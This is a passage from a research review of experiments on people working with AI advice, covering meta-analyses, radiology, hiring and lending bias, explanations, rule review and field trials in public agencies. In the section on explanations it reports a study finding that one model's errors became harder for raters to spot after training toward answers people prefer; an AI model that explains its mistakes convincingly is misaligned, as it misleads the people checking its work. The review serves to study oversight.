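*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*.

*M*₁ is the average score of the combination, *M*₂ is the average score it is compared with, and *s* is the standard deviation within the groups. *J* is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9) for *N* participants, or 0.98 for 40 participants. If adjudicators each decided 100 test claims and their scores had a standard deviation of 5 claims, a *g* of 0.64 would mean about three more correct decisions each.

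The score to beat is that of people alone for augmentation, and that of the better party for synergy.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effects behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

The last row matters because most experiments on generative AI did not test the AI alone. The 2026 synergy figure comes from 54 experiments, which may differ from the others in ways nobody has measured. Excluding eight outliers reduces the loss to −0.20.

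Results also varied widely between experiments. The *I*² statistic estimates how much of this variation is real rather than due to chance in who took part. For synergy, it was 97.7 percent in the 2024 analysis and 93.8 percent in the 2026 one. An average of −0.35 is therefore a poor predictor of the result in any particular office.

In the 2024 analysis, the results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outscored the AI, the combination beat people by 0.46. Where the AI outscored people, the combination beat people by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the AI. The gain of 0.46 would be impossible if the combination always scored between people and the AI. In the experiments where people were better, they must have gained more by following the AI when it was right than they lost by following it when it was wrong.

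Synergy also varied with the type of task. It averaged −0.27 in tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a caseworker does when granting or denying a claim. These tasks supplied about 85 percent of the effects. Synergy averaged +0.19 in tasks such as writing, but with only 34 effects, the true average could easily be zero.

The 2026 analysis again found more augmentation when the AI was stronger than the person. It also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, an arrangement close to the Colorado tool's. These findings are suggestive at best, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature in a separate regression without correcting for the number of tests. The features also overlap. For example, experiments that divide the work may also recruit more skilled people. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory and ask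 for controlled experiments. The two analyses also differ on whether explanations help.

The estimates of augmentation are probably somewhat too high, because in both analyses smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone. This pattern can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Neither analysis found clear evidence of the pattern for synergy, and a bias toward publishing positive results would in any case raise the synergy estimate.

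AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis. They followed citations to 15,495 records, screened the abstracts, reviewed the 2,403 papers that passed, and extracted the numbers from the 420 that qualified. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent built on a different company's model also checked 30. The agent agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. But almost one paper in ten could contain errors even if a sample of 30 showed none, and different models can make the same mistake. The similarity to the 2024 results is more reassuring, because the researchers extracted those themselves from an almost entirely different set of papers.

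The 2026 analysis excludes rule-based decision aids, which is a more important limitation for a comparison of three kinds of system. It can't show whether an adjudicator does better with a language model than with a good checklist, or whether an adjudicator using either one would do better than a points formula running alone.

### Fake reviews and woodpeckers

To illustrate why it matters whether the human or the AI is stronger, Vaccaro and colleagues use an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Online workers each classified 30 items, either judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, or identifying birds from photographs. The AI was a mock-up with answers fixed in advance. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only 2 of 5 from one difficult group and 1 of 5 from another, for an overall accuracy of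 73 percent. The researchers told participants that it was 90 percent accurate.

People alone got 55 percent of the hotel reviews right. People with the AI got 69 percent, but they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. With the birds, people alone got 81 percent right and people with the AI got 90 percent, which was also better than the AI did alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one would have little basis for overruling the AI, and would do so at the wrong times. This is a hypothesis, since the two tasks also differ in other ways, such as the number of possible answers, which is two for the review task and ten for the other.

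The combined scores of 69 and 90 percent also appear to come from a group that had extra help. Cabrera and colleagues showed some participants only the AI's answer. Others also saw a warning whenever an item belonged to a group on which the AI did badly, along with its accuracy for that group. The warnings had different effects in the two tasks, and the difference mostly supports the hypothesis. One difficult group consisted of two similar woodpeckers, which participants without any AI could tell apart reasonably well. Participants who saw only the AI's answer did worse because they trusted it, and the warning reversed that decline.

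In the hotel task, the AI did badly on reviews under 50 words and on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Warnings made no detectable difference to accuracy on those reviews. Participants who knew the AI was probably wrong still had to decide what to do, and most couldn't judge the review themselves. If an AI is right 20 percent of the time on a yes/no question, the opposite answer is right 80 percent of the time. A fixed rule that reversed the AI's answer on the two difficult groups and accepted it on all other reviews would have got 26 of 30 right (87 percent), more than people alone, the AI alone or the two together, without anyone having to read the reviews.

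In the same experiment, being more accurate than the AI wasn't enough for people to benefit from its help. In another task, people classified satellite images with about 90 percent accuracy on their own, well above the AI's 73 percent. Neither the AI nor the warnings significantly changed their overall score. Cabrera and colleagues think people had too little room to improve. With about 25 participants in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

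### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

People in the loop are supposed to prevent discrimination as well as protect accuracy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

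To collect real behaviour to predict, the researchers had a separate group of 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, somewhat less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI used neither. Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The researchers paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also told them which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

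The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. The centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The professionals paid little attention to either AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

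The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove the existing nationality bias. Participants' own prejudices affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

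So the overseers probably reduced the discrimination, but they did not eliminate it. The generic AI favoured men so strongly that following it exactly would have excluded more women than the professionals did. The overseers also weakened the effect of its useful advice. They had a financial reason to follow the generic models, which were the more accurate ones, at about 91 percent against 85 in the researchers' own checks. An employer who rewards hiring managers only for performance creates much the same conflict. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

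### Radiologists and other doctors

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment on experts, in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The experiment is a few years old, as the first version of the paper dates from July 2023 and the AI, a model called CheXpert, from 2019.

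Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The AI never had the clinical history, so that information was private to the radiologists. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the standard of correctness.

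The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Their estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4 percent.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's prediction helped when it put the probability of a condition near zero, and did harm when it gave an intermediate probability. It helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who had been correctly confident that the condition was absent. Someone who combined evidence correctly would never do worse on average after seeing an extra prediction, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly. According to Agarwal and colleagues, they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement and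 showed correlation neglect, ignoring the overlap between their own reading of an image and the AI's.

The researchers then calculated how best to allocate the cases, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time. They found that most should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. This supports referral, but it casts doubt on the practice in many offices of showing every caseworker a score on every case.

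Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data on the same radiologists over a wider set of 15 findings. Their accuracy was 90.1 percent without AI and 90.6 percent with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their record gained more, presumably because they knew better when they needed help. A typical difference between radiologists on either measure was associated with a difference in gain of well under one percentage point, so choosing staff on this basis would have only a small effect on an office's results.

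Later experiments with language models have given mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it gained little of the possible improvement.

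Medical students seem to lose less of a language model's accuracy when they work with one. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those with a model diagnosed 77.5 percent of cases correctly, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85 percent and zero. The smaller loss may be because the students had less confidence in their own first answers, used a better model, or had cases that suited it. The comparison can't show whether the students improved on the model's own answers.

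Experiments on catching the AI's errors are less encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

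This seems to contradict the finding that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but differences between the two studies could explain it. Dratsch's readers had just seen the system be right ten times in a row, and it gave them one definite category instead of a probability. Both findings could also be true of the same reader. Someone who follows an adviser half the time, without being able to tell when it is right, will reject some good advice and accept some bad advice.

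### Judging separately, then combining

If people are poor at deciding when to take advice, one remedy is to take that decision away from them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority of the three judgements decides.

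Berger and colleagues compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. They used 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos, news headlines, rearrest and several kinds of review. The procedure was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51 percent of the time and a second person's vote was little better than chance.

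The gain comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree, about a third of the total. When the AI was right and the first person was initially wrong, people who saw its advice switched to the correct answer 34 percent of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47 percent of the time, presumably because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Because the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases, the procedure was more accurate overall. But it is worse at catching the AI's errors, which is what many people want a human in the loop to do.

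How this would turn out for the benefits office depends on whether its reviewers make the same mistakes as each other. On the 2,000 uncertain claims, the model is right 72 percent of the time and reviewers 82 percent. If all errors are independent, the formula for the procedure's accuracy is

*p*ₕ*p*ₐ + *p*ₕ²(1 − *p*ₐ) + (1 − *p*ₕ)*p*ₐ*p*ₕ,

where *p*ₕ is the accuracy of a reviewer and *p*ₐ that of the model. The terms cover the cases in which the first reviewer and the model are both right, those in which the two reviewers outvote a wrong model, and those in which the second reviewer and the model outvote the first. The result is 88 percent, or about 1,770 correct decisions, against 1,640 for a single reviewer working alone. The office would need a second reviewer on 718 claims, at a cost of $7,180, and would avoid about $26,000 worth of errors.

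If second reviewers instead resolve disagreements only as well as people did in Berger's data, the total falls to about 1,580, and the office would have done better with one reviewer and no vote. In that data, people sided with the model in 71 percent of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 47 percent of the cases where it was wrong. Those rates come from tasks in which people were mostly weaker than the AI, so they may be too pessimistic for reviewers who are better than the model. An office could check this with little effort by having two people decide the same few hundred claims.

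The comparison also somewhat favored the procedure, which uses a second person for 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, while the usual arrangement uses only one person per case. A fairer test would give both the same number of working hours. Berger and colleagues also did not run the procedure. They calculated its results by pairing people who had judged the same cases separately, so no second person knew that a case was in dispute or spent a whole day on difficult cases. The procedure does not guarantee synergy either. Where people with advice did worse than the AI alone, it narrowed the gap but did not necessarily close it.

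Even so, it has practical appeal for organisations with a few excellent staff and many average ones. Pairing a weak first judge with a strong second one raised accuracy by 17 points compared with giving the weak judge advice, while pairing any first judge with a weak second one slightly lowered accuracy. Senior adjudicators should therefore settle the disagreements, roughly as they already do in appeals.

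### Conditions missing from the laboratory

Most of these experiments leave out information that only the person has, although such information is the best argument for involving a person. The hotel worker and the AI read the same review. In the hiring experiment, the researchers deliberately trained their models on the same facts that the professionals saw. Participants later said that they added value by judging an applicant's particular situation, but they never met the applicants. The main exception is clinical history, which helped. The average synergy figures may therefore understate what an adjudicator who can telephone the employer would add, and some field trials do show more favourable results.

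The stakes in these experiments are also low. Cabrera and colleagues paid participants $2 for 15 minutes, and wrong answers did not affect any hotel guests. People may take more care over real decisions, or they may become more defensive and override the AI less. Low stakes may not matter much for experts doing familiar work. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment were about as accurate as those who had originally read the same images for the hospital, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

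Laboratory experiments give participants little time to discover an AI's weaknesses. Participants typically see a few dozen cases, often without learning which decisions were right. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the tool's positive findings at first but only 12 percent by the second year, a change that an experiment lasting an afternoon would miss. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully.

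The AI used in laboratory experiments also makes far more mistakes than an office would tolerate. It was wrong on 27 percent of the items in the hotel and bird tasks and on 30 percent of the later mammograms. The benefits office's model is wrong on 3 percent of its confident claims. A reviewer who sees one error in 33 cases may be less alert than one who sees one in four.

Finally, researchers need to know the right answers beforehand, so they can hardly include an event that nobody foresaw. A set of bird photographs contains nothing like the forced resignations that caused errors in the benefits office's model. The mammogram study came closest to testing such an event, because its AI became unreliable without warning after ten correct suggestions. Most readers accepted most of the wrong suggestions, though they had only 40 cases in which to notice the change.

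## Experiments on whether people can understand and check the system

People can correct a system only if they notice its mistakes, and designers often try to help them by making the system more transparent. Transparency can mean that people can read the procedure behind a decision, predict what the system would decide in another case, or notice when its answer is wrong, and one of these doesn't guarantee the others. In experiments, people predict a system's decisions more easily when its procedure is simple and visible, but explanations have a weaker and less consistent effect on whether people catch errors.

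### Two explanations of one denial

A small rule-based system might check the care worker's claim against this list and stop at the first line that applies:

1. Earnings below the threshold: deny.
2. Laid off: pay.
3. Quit, with a listed good cause selected: pay.
4. Anything else: deny.

Her claim reaches line 4. The list is easy to read and use for predictions, and a reader who also sees her form can notice that no line refers to the comments box.

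The trained model's score of 0.31 has no such list behind it. Software can still produce a *feature-based explanation*, which divides the score among the inputs. With invented numbers, hers might look like this:

| Input | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting point (average claim) | 0.62 |
| Ticked "quit" | −0.34 |
| Employer disputes her account | −0.08 |
| Earnings above the threshold | +0.04 |
| Comment mentions staffing | +0.07 |
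| **Score** | **0.31** |

This table summarises how the model treated one claim and is not the procedure itself. It is also a poor guide to predicting how the score would change. If she had ticked "laid off" instead, the score would not necessarily have risen by 0.34, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. To notice an error, a reader would have to know already that 0.07 is too little credit for a complaint about staffing, because the table does not show this.

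A caseworker can give her reasons in plain sentences, which are easier to read than the table. But her next decision may be harder to predict than the output of the four-line list, especially if she leaves out something that influenced her.

### Why long rule lists become unreadable

Four lines are readable because people can keep all of them in mind. Unemployment insurance has about 3,600 requirements, which interact even if each is a clear sentence. In an ordered list, line 900 applies only to claims that the first 899 lines have left undecided, so nobody can tell what it does without reading those lines too. If any two requirements can affect each other, there are 6 pairs to check among 4 requirements and almost 6.5 million among 3,600.

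A large rule-based system can print the few rules that decided a claim, and the claimant can check them. But as the system grows, it becomes much harder to understand what it does as a whole, or to predict which other decisions will change when someone edits a rule.

### Apartment prices and a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that people can have trouble with as few as eight inputs. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula. Some participants had a formula with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. About half of each group could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while the rest saw only the prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the two formulas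 almost always gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed.

In the main experiment, participants guessed what the formula would predict for each of 12 apartments, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Participants who saw the two-input formula with its weights were best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw all eight weights were worst, even below those who saw no weights.

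Being able to predict the formula did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the two-input formula followed it no more closely than those given the hidden eight-input one, although its predictions were better than their own estimates. Both formulas overpriced the last apartment, an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because they added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see that weight corrected the price less than those who couldn't.

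The later experiments suggest that the weights had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. When participants estimated every price before learning about the formula, those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out which apartments were unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. A benefits office could therefore have caseworkers read the claim before they see any explanation, and could flag anything unusual, such as a comment that no rule covers. But these participants were members of the public, and the researchers tested error-catching on only two apartments, so the effect on adjudicators could be much smaller.

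### Clinicians shown a biased model

Professionals can also miss a flaw that an explanation shows them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 trial in which hospital clinicians in 13 US states each saw a series of AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged why patients had respiratory failure, using real cases with chest X-rays, University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports. Half also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model.

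Clinicians were about 73 percent accurate without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. Clinicians also saw deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps for these models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but they did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

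A heatmap shows where the model found its information, but not what the model inferred from it. To detect the bias, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age as a substitute for signs of pneumonia. A sentence saying that the model relied on age might have worked better, though the study didn't test one. The result is still a problem for the US Food and Drug Administration, which has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

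Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent unaided, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when they also had a heatmap, and the last increase could easily be due to chance. In another experiment in the review, 118 non-experts reported better understanding from *counterfactual* explanations, which show what would have changed the result, than from two feature-based methods. A claimant would probably also rather know what would have got her claim paid than see a list of weights, but people who feel they understand a system may still miss its errors.

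### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain an answer in fluent sentences, which are easier to follow than heatmaps but may also be more persuasive than they should be. Experiments from 2026 had conflicting results on whether such explanations help people catch errors.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made 30 percent of the answers wrong. Each participant had either the full article, three relevant passages or a language model's explanation.

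| Help provided | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Errors caught (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 75% |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 80% |
| Language model's explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Both percentages include the right answers that people accepted. The acceptance rate adds the errors they accepted, while the accuracy rate adds the errors they rejected. If *e* is the share of errors they caught,

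acceptance − accuracy = 0.3 × (1 − 2*e*).

People with the explanation missed more than half the errors but accepted nearly all the correct answers, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. An office that looked only at overall accuracy and speed might choose to use the explanations without noticing how few errors its staff caught.

The design probably exaggerated the problem. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they prompted the model to justify the answer it was given. Participants therefore had reason to treat a defence of the answer as an independent check. An explanation that argued both sides might do less harm.

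People also seem to value the original evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a disputed claim or do more research. Participants most often named the underlying documents as useful, regardless of whether the AI was right or they had an explanation. When they had an explanation, they used the documents less but went back to them if it seemed flawed.

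*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. Participants answered ten logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on six of them. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5 percent right. Those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5 percent right, better than the AI's own 60 percent. They accepted more of the AI's correct answers (89 against 62.5 percent) and reached the right answer more often when the AI was wrong (47.5 against 27.5 percent). Explanations written by human experts helped less, raising the overall score to 55.5 percent.

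Each group had 20 people and each person faced four AI errors, so 47.5 and 27.5 percent correspond to only 38 and 22 corrected errors out of 80. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them. People with explanations beat the AI, but the experiment can't establish synergy because nobody answered these questions without AI.

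Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people were 37.0 percent accurate on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In another experiment, people corrected 16 percent of the AI's errors when shown a language model's explanation and 37.5 percent when shown the AI's probabilities, though differences of that size between such small groups could be due to chance.

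One possible reason for the contrast is that readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the wording of the question. It is harder to check a paragraph about shapes against a picture, and participants in the fact-checking task who saw only the explanation had no article to check it against. If this is right, an explanation for a caseworker should point to the line in the employer's statement that supports it. But being able to check the steps doesn't always help. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 84 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 81 percent when they also saw the model's working. The difference is too small to show that the working did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

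Zhu and colleagues also propose a better way to score explanations. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a rater who accepts every answer will also be right 90 percent of the time but catch no errors. Their measure therefore sorts answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether raters judge it correctly without an explanation, and averages a rater's success across the groups. A rater who accepts everything scores 50 percent. When language models stood in for human raters, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores. One model's errors also became harder to spot after developers trained it to give answers that people prefer. On school arithmetic, raters caught 72 percent of one difficult group of errors before that training and 60 percent after it. A better model may therefore make fewer mistakes but explain the remaining ones more convincingly.

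### Why the meta-analyses disagree about explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations had no significant effect on synergy. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people using generative AI improved more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

Explanations can easily produce augmentation without synergy. Suppose a caseworker is right on 70 percent of a set of claims and the model is right on 90 percent. An explanation that persuades her to accept every answer raises her score by 20 percentage points. That counts as augmentation, even though she has caught none of the model's errors, but it isn't synergy, because she does no better than the model.

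This can't be the whole reason, since the 2024 analysis found no significant effect on augmentation either. The AI also differed, as most of the earlier systems were not generative. Their explanations would often have been weights or heatmaps, while a language model's explanation may contain facts and arguments that help with the task. The 2026 analysis also had many more results and could detect a smaller effect.

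The association is also exploratory, like the 2026 analysis's other comparisons between experiments. Experiments that assign explanations at random are better evidence, but those from 2026 had mixed results.

### How far to trust a caseworker's reasons

The main reason for thinking that a person makes decisions more interpretable is that claimants can ask a caseworker why she denied a claim, but this works only if she knows the reason.

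Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known example, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

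Psychologists still disagree about how well people can report their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1984, in a passage quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, that what people say about their thinking is "a rich source of data". *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* contrasts mental arithmetic, whose steps people can report, with early visual processing, whose steps they can't, and describes psychologists as divided over which of these is more like making a choice. Both kinds of process may occur in a benefits office. An adjudicator can probably report how she compared earnings with a threshold, but she may be much less reliable about why she believed the employer and not the care worker.

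Even an accurate report needn't come from looking inward. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* explains that people can also infer how their minds work from their own behaviour or from general theories about people. An accurate inference is just as useful to a claimant, but if the adjudicator is only inferring her motives, an auditor with a thousand of her past decisions might infer them more accurately. One clinician quoted in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* described doctors' work in similar terms, saying, "We work in a complete black box; they don't question us."

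A score on the screen is another influence that a caseworker might fail to report. An office could test for this by showing different caseworkers the same file with different scores. If their decisions follow the score but their written reasons never mention it, the reasons are incomplete. The fact-checkers in Warren's experiment may also have left out influences, because the experiment relied on their own reports of which information they had found useful.

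Reasons can still be worth requiring even if they don't identify the real cause of the decision. Suppose the denial letter says that the care worker never raised staffing with her employer before she left. If she has an email proving that she did, she can show that the stated basis for the decision is false, whatever influenced the adjudicator. She could not rebut a score of 0.31 in this way. A written reason can therefore serve as a justification that people can test against the facts and the law, even when it doesn't explain how the adjudicator reached the decision.

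This defence has limits, because an adjudicator who tends to disbelieve care workers may still give a plausible reason in each letter, and the pattern will appear only in statistics covering many decisions. A rule-based denial also states a ground that the claimant can contest, namely that she selected no listed good cause. A caseworker's reasons are therefore a clear improvement on a bare score, but not necessarily on written rules.

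### Reviewing rules instead of cases

People can also check a system before it decides anything, by reviewing its rules. This is practical only if the rules are readable, and language models have made readable rules easier to write. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write rules for predicting which start-up founders would succeed. They gave the model profiles of 120 founders, and it wrote short Python rules, each with a name and a description. One rule checks whether a founder attended a university ranked in the world's top 50 and has already sold a company or taken one public. The code then runs without the language model, so the same profile always gets the same answer.

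The researchers kept a rule if it matched between 1 and 50 percent of founders and those founders succeeded more often than average, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Of the founders the final system selected, 37.5 percent had succeeded, compared with 30 percent of those GPT-4o selected when it judged profiles directly and 9 percent of all founders. On a measure that also penalises missed successes, the system scored 25.0 percent, slightly below GPT-4o's 25.7 percent.

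This filter was purely statistical, with no human review, so it will keep a rule about elite universities as long as the rule predicts success. Because the code is readable, a human reviewer could object that the rule is unfair. But the final system adds up the weighted results of every rule, so anyone trying to understand a founder's score has to work through a longer version of the apartment formula.

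In their kidney-allocation study, Pollack and colleagues propose that each rule should pass a review before it decides cases alone. The rules identify kidneys that will probably be hard to place, so that they can be offered outside the usual waiting-list order before they deteriorate. A reviewer can keep a rule, send the kidneys it covers to people for individual decisions, or propose the opposite action. The 113 rules covered 20,181 test kidneys, so reviewing the rules takes far less work than reviewing every kidney. The design also limits problems from interacting rules, because one of its two rule sets matches each kidney to exactly one rule and the other acts only when all applicable rules agree.

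In a trial run on past data, the reviewer kept 62 rules, referred 43 and proposed reversing 8, which left 81 percent of all test kidneys eligible for automation. One of the eight was a rule for departing from the usual order for certain kidneys with good overall donor scores but very high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. Recent research suggests that injured kidneys don't necessarily fail sooner after a transplant, so the rule may have preserved an outdated reluctance to accept them. Testing the rule against past decisions could not have revealed this, because those decisions reflected the same reluctance.

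The reviewer in this trial, however, was a language-model agent that chose its own literature and criteria. The researchers had also told it to prioritize rules based on creatinine, and six of the eight proposed reversals concerned kidney injury, so the result partly reflects their instructions. Whether clinicians would make the same choices is unknown. Even before the review, the system with readable rules was slightly less accurate than a less readable model. It was right on 80.2 percent of kidneys, against 81.5 percent, and the penalty for its errors was 9.1 percent higher on the researchers' scale.

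Once a rule passes review, nobody looks at the individual kidneys it covers, so those decisions are fully automated. A reviewer can remove a bad rule, but she can't add private information about a particular case, as an adjudicator could by mentioning the inspectors' visit to the care home. She may also overlook a bad rule, as many participants in the apartment experiment overlooked a faulty weight on the screen. Pollack and colleagues give the example of a learned rule that depends on the donor being under 65 centimetres tall. Anyone can read that rule, but a reviewer has to realise that height may only be a proxy for being under two years old.

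## Field trials in courts, public agencies and medical screening

Unlike most laboratory experiments, field trials test people and systems on real arrestees, children and patients, and staff can use whatever else they know. In some trials, people contributed more than the laboratory results would suggest. But the comparison is usually weaker, because hardly any trials let the system decide alone.

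### Outcomes that nobody sees

Testing the AI alone takes little work in a laboratory, because researchers already have its answers and only need to mark them. In a court or a child-protection agency, someone has to act on those answers, which the law may forbid. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in a Colorado county where letting the risk score decide would have broken state law, because social workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse however low the child's score.

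Researchers can instead compare a system's recommendations with what people decided, but they see outcomes only for the option somebody chose, a problem called *selective labels*. If a judge requires an arrestee to post cash bail, nobody learns how the arrestee would have behaved if released without it. Benefit claims are easier to assess because a senior adjudicator can reopen a denied claim and work out whether the claimant was legally entitled to the benefit.

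Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how a simple experiment gets around part of the problem. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without a risk score and another 1,000 with one, and chance determines which cases come with the score. These numbers are invented:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| No bail, later committed a crime | 150 | 130 |
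| No bail, committed no crime | 600 | 610 |
| Cash bail, so behaviour without bail unknown | 250 | 260 |

Because of the random split, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime without bail. With the score, the judge let 10 more of those people go without bail, and so must have required bail unnecessarily from 10 fewer. The judge also let go 20 fewer people who then committed a crime. The score therefore prevented 30 errors, even though nobody knows how many errors the judge made in total. (Arrestees must not know whether the judge saw a score, since that could affect how they behave.)

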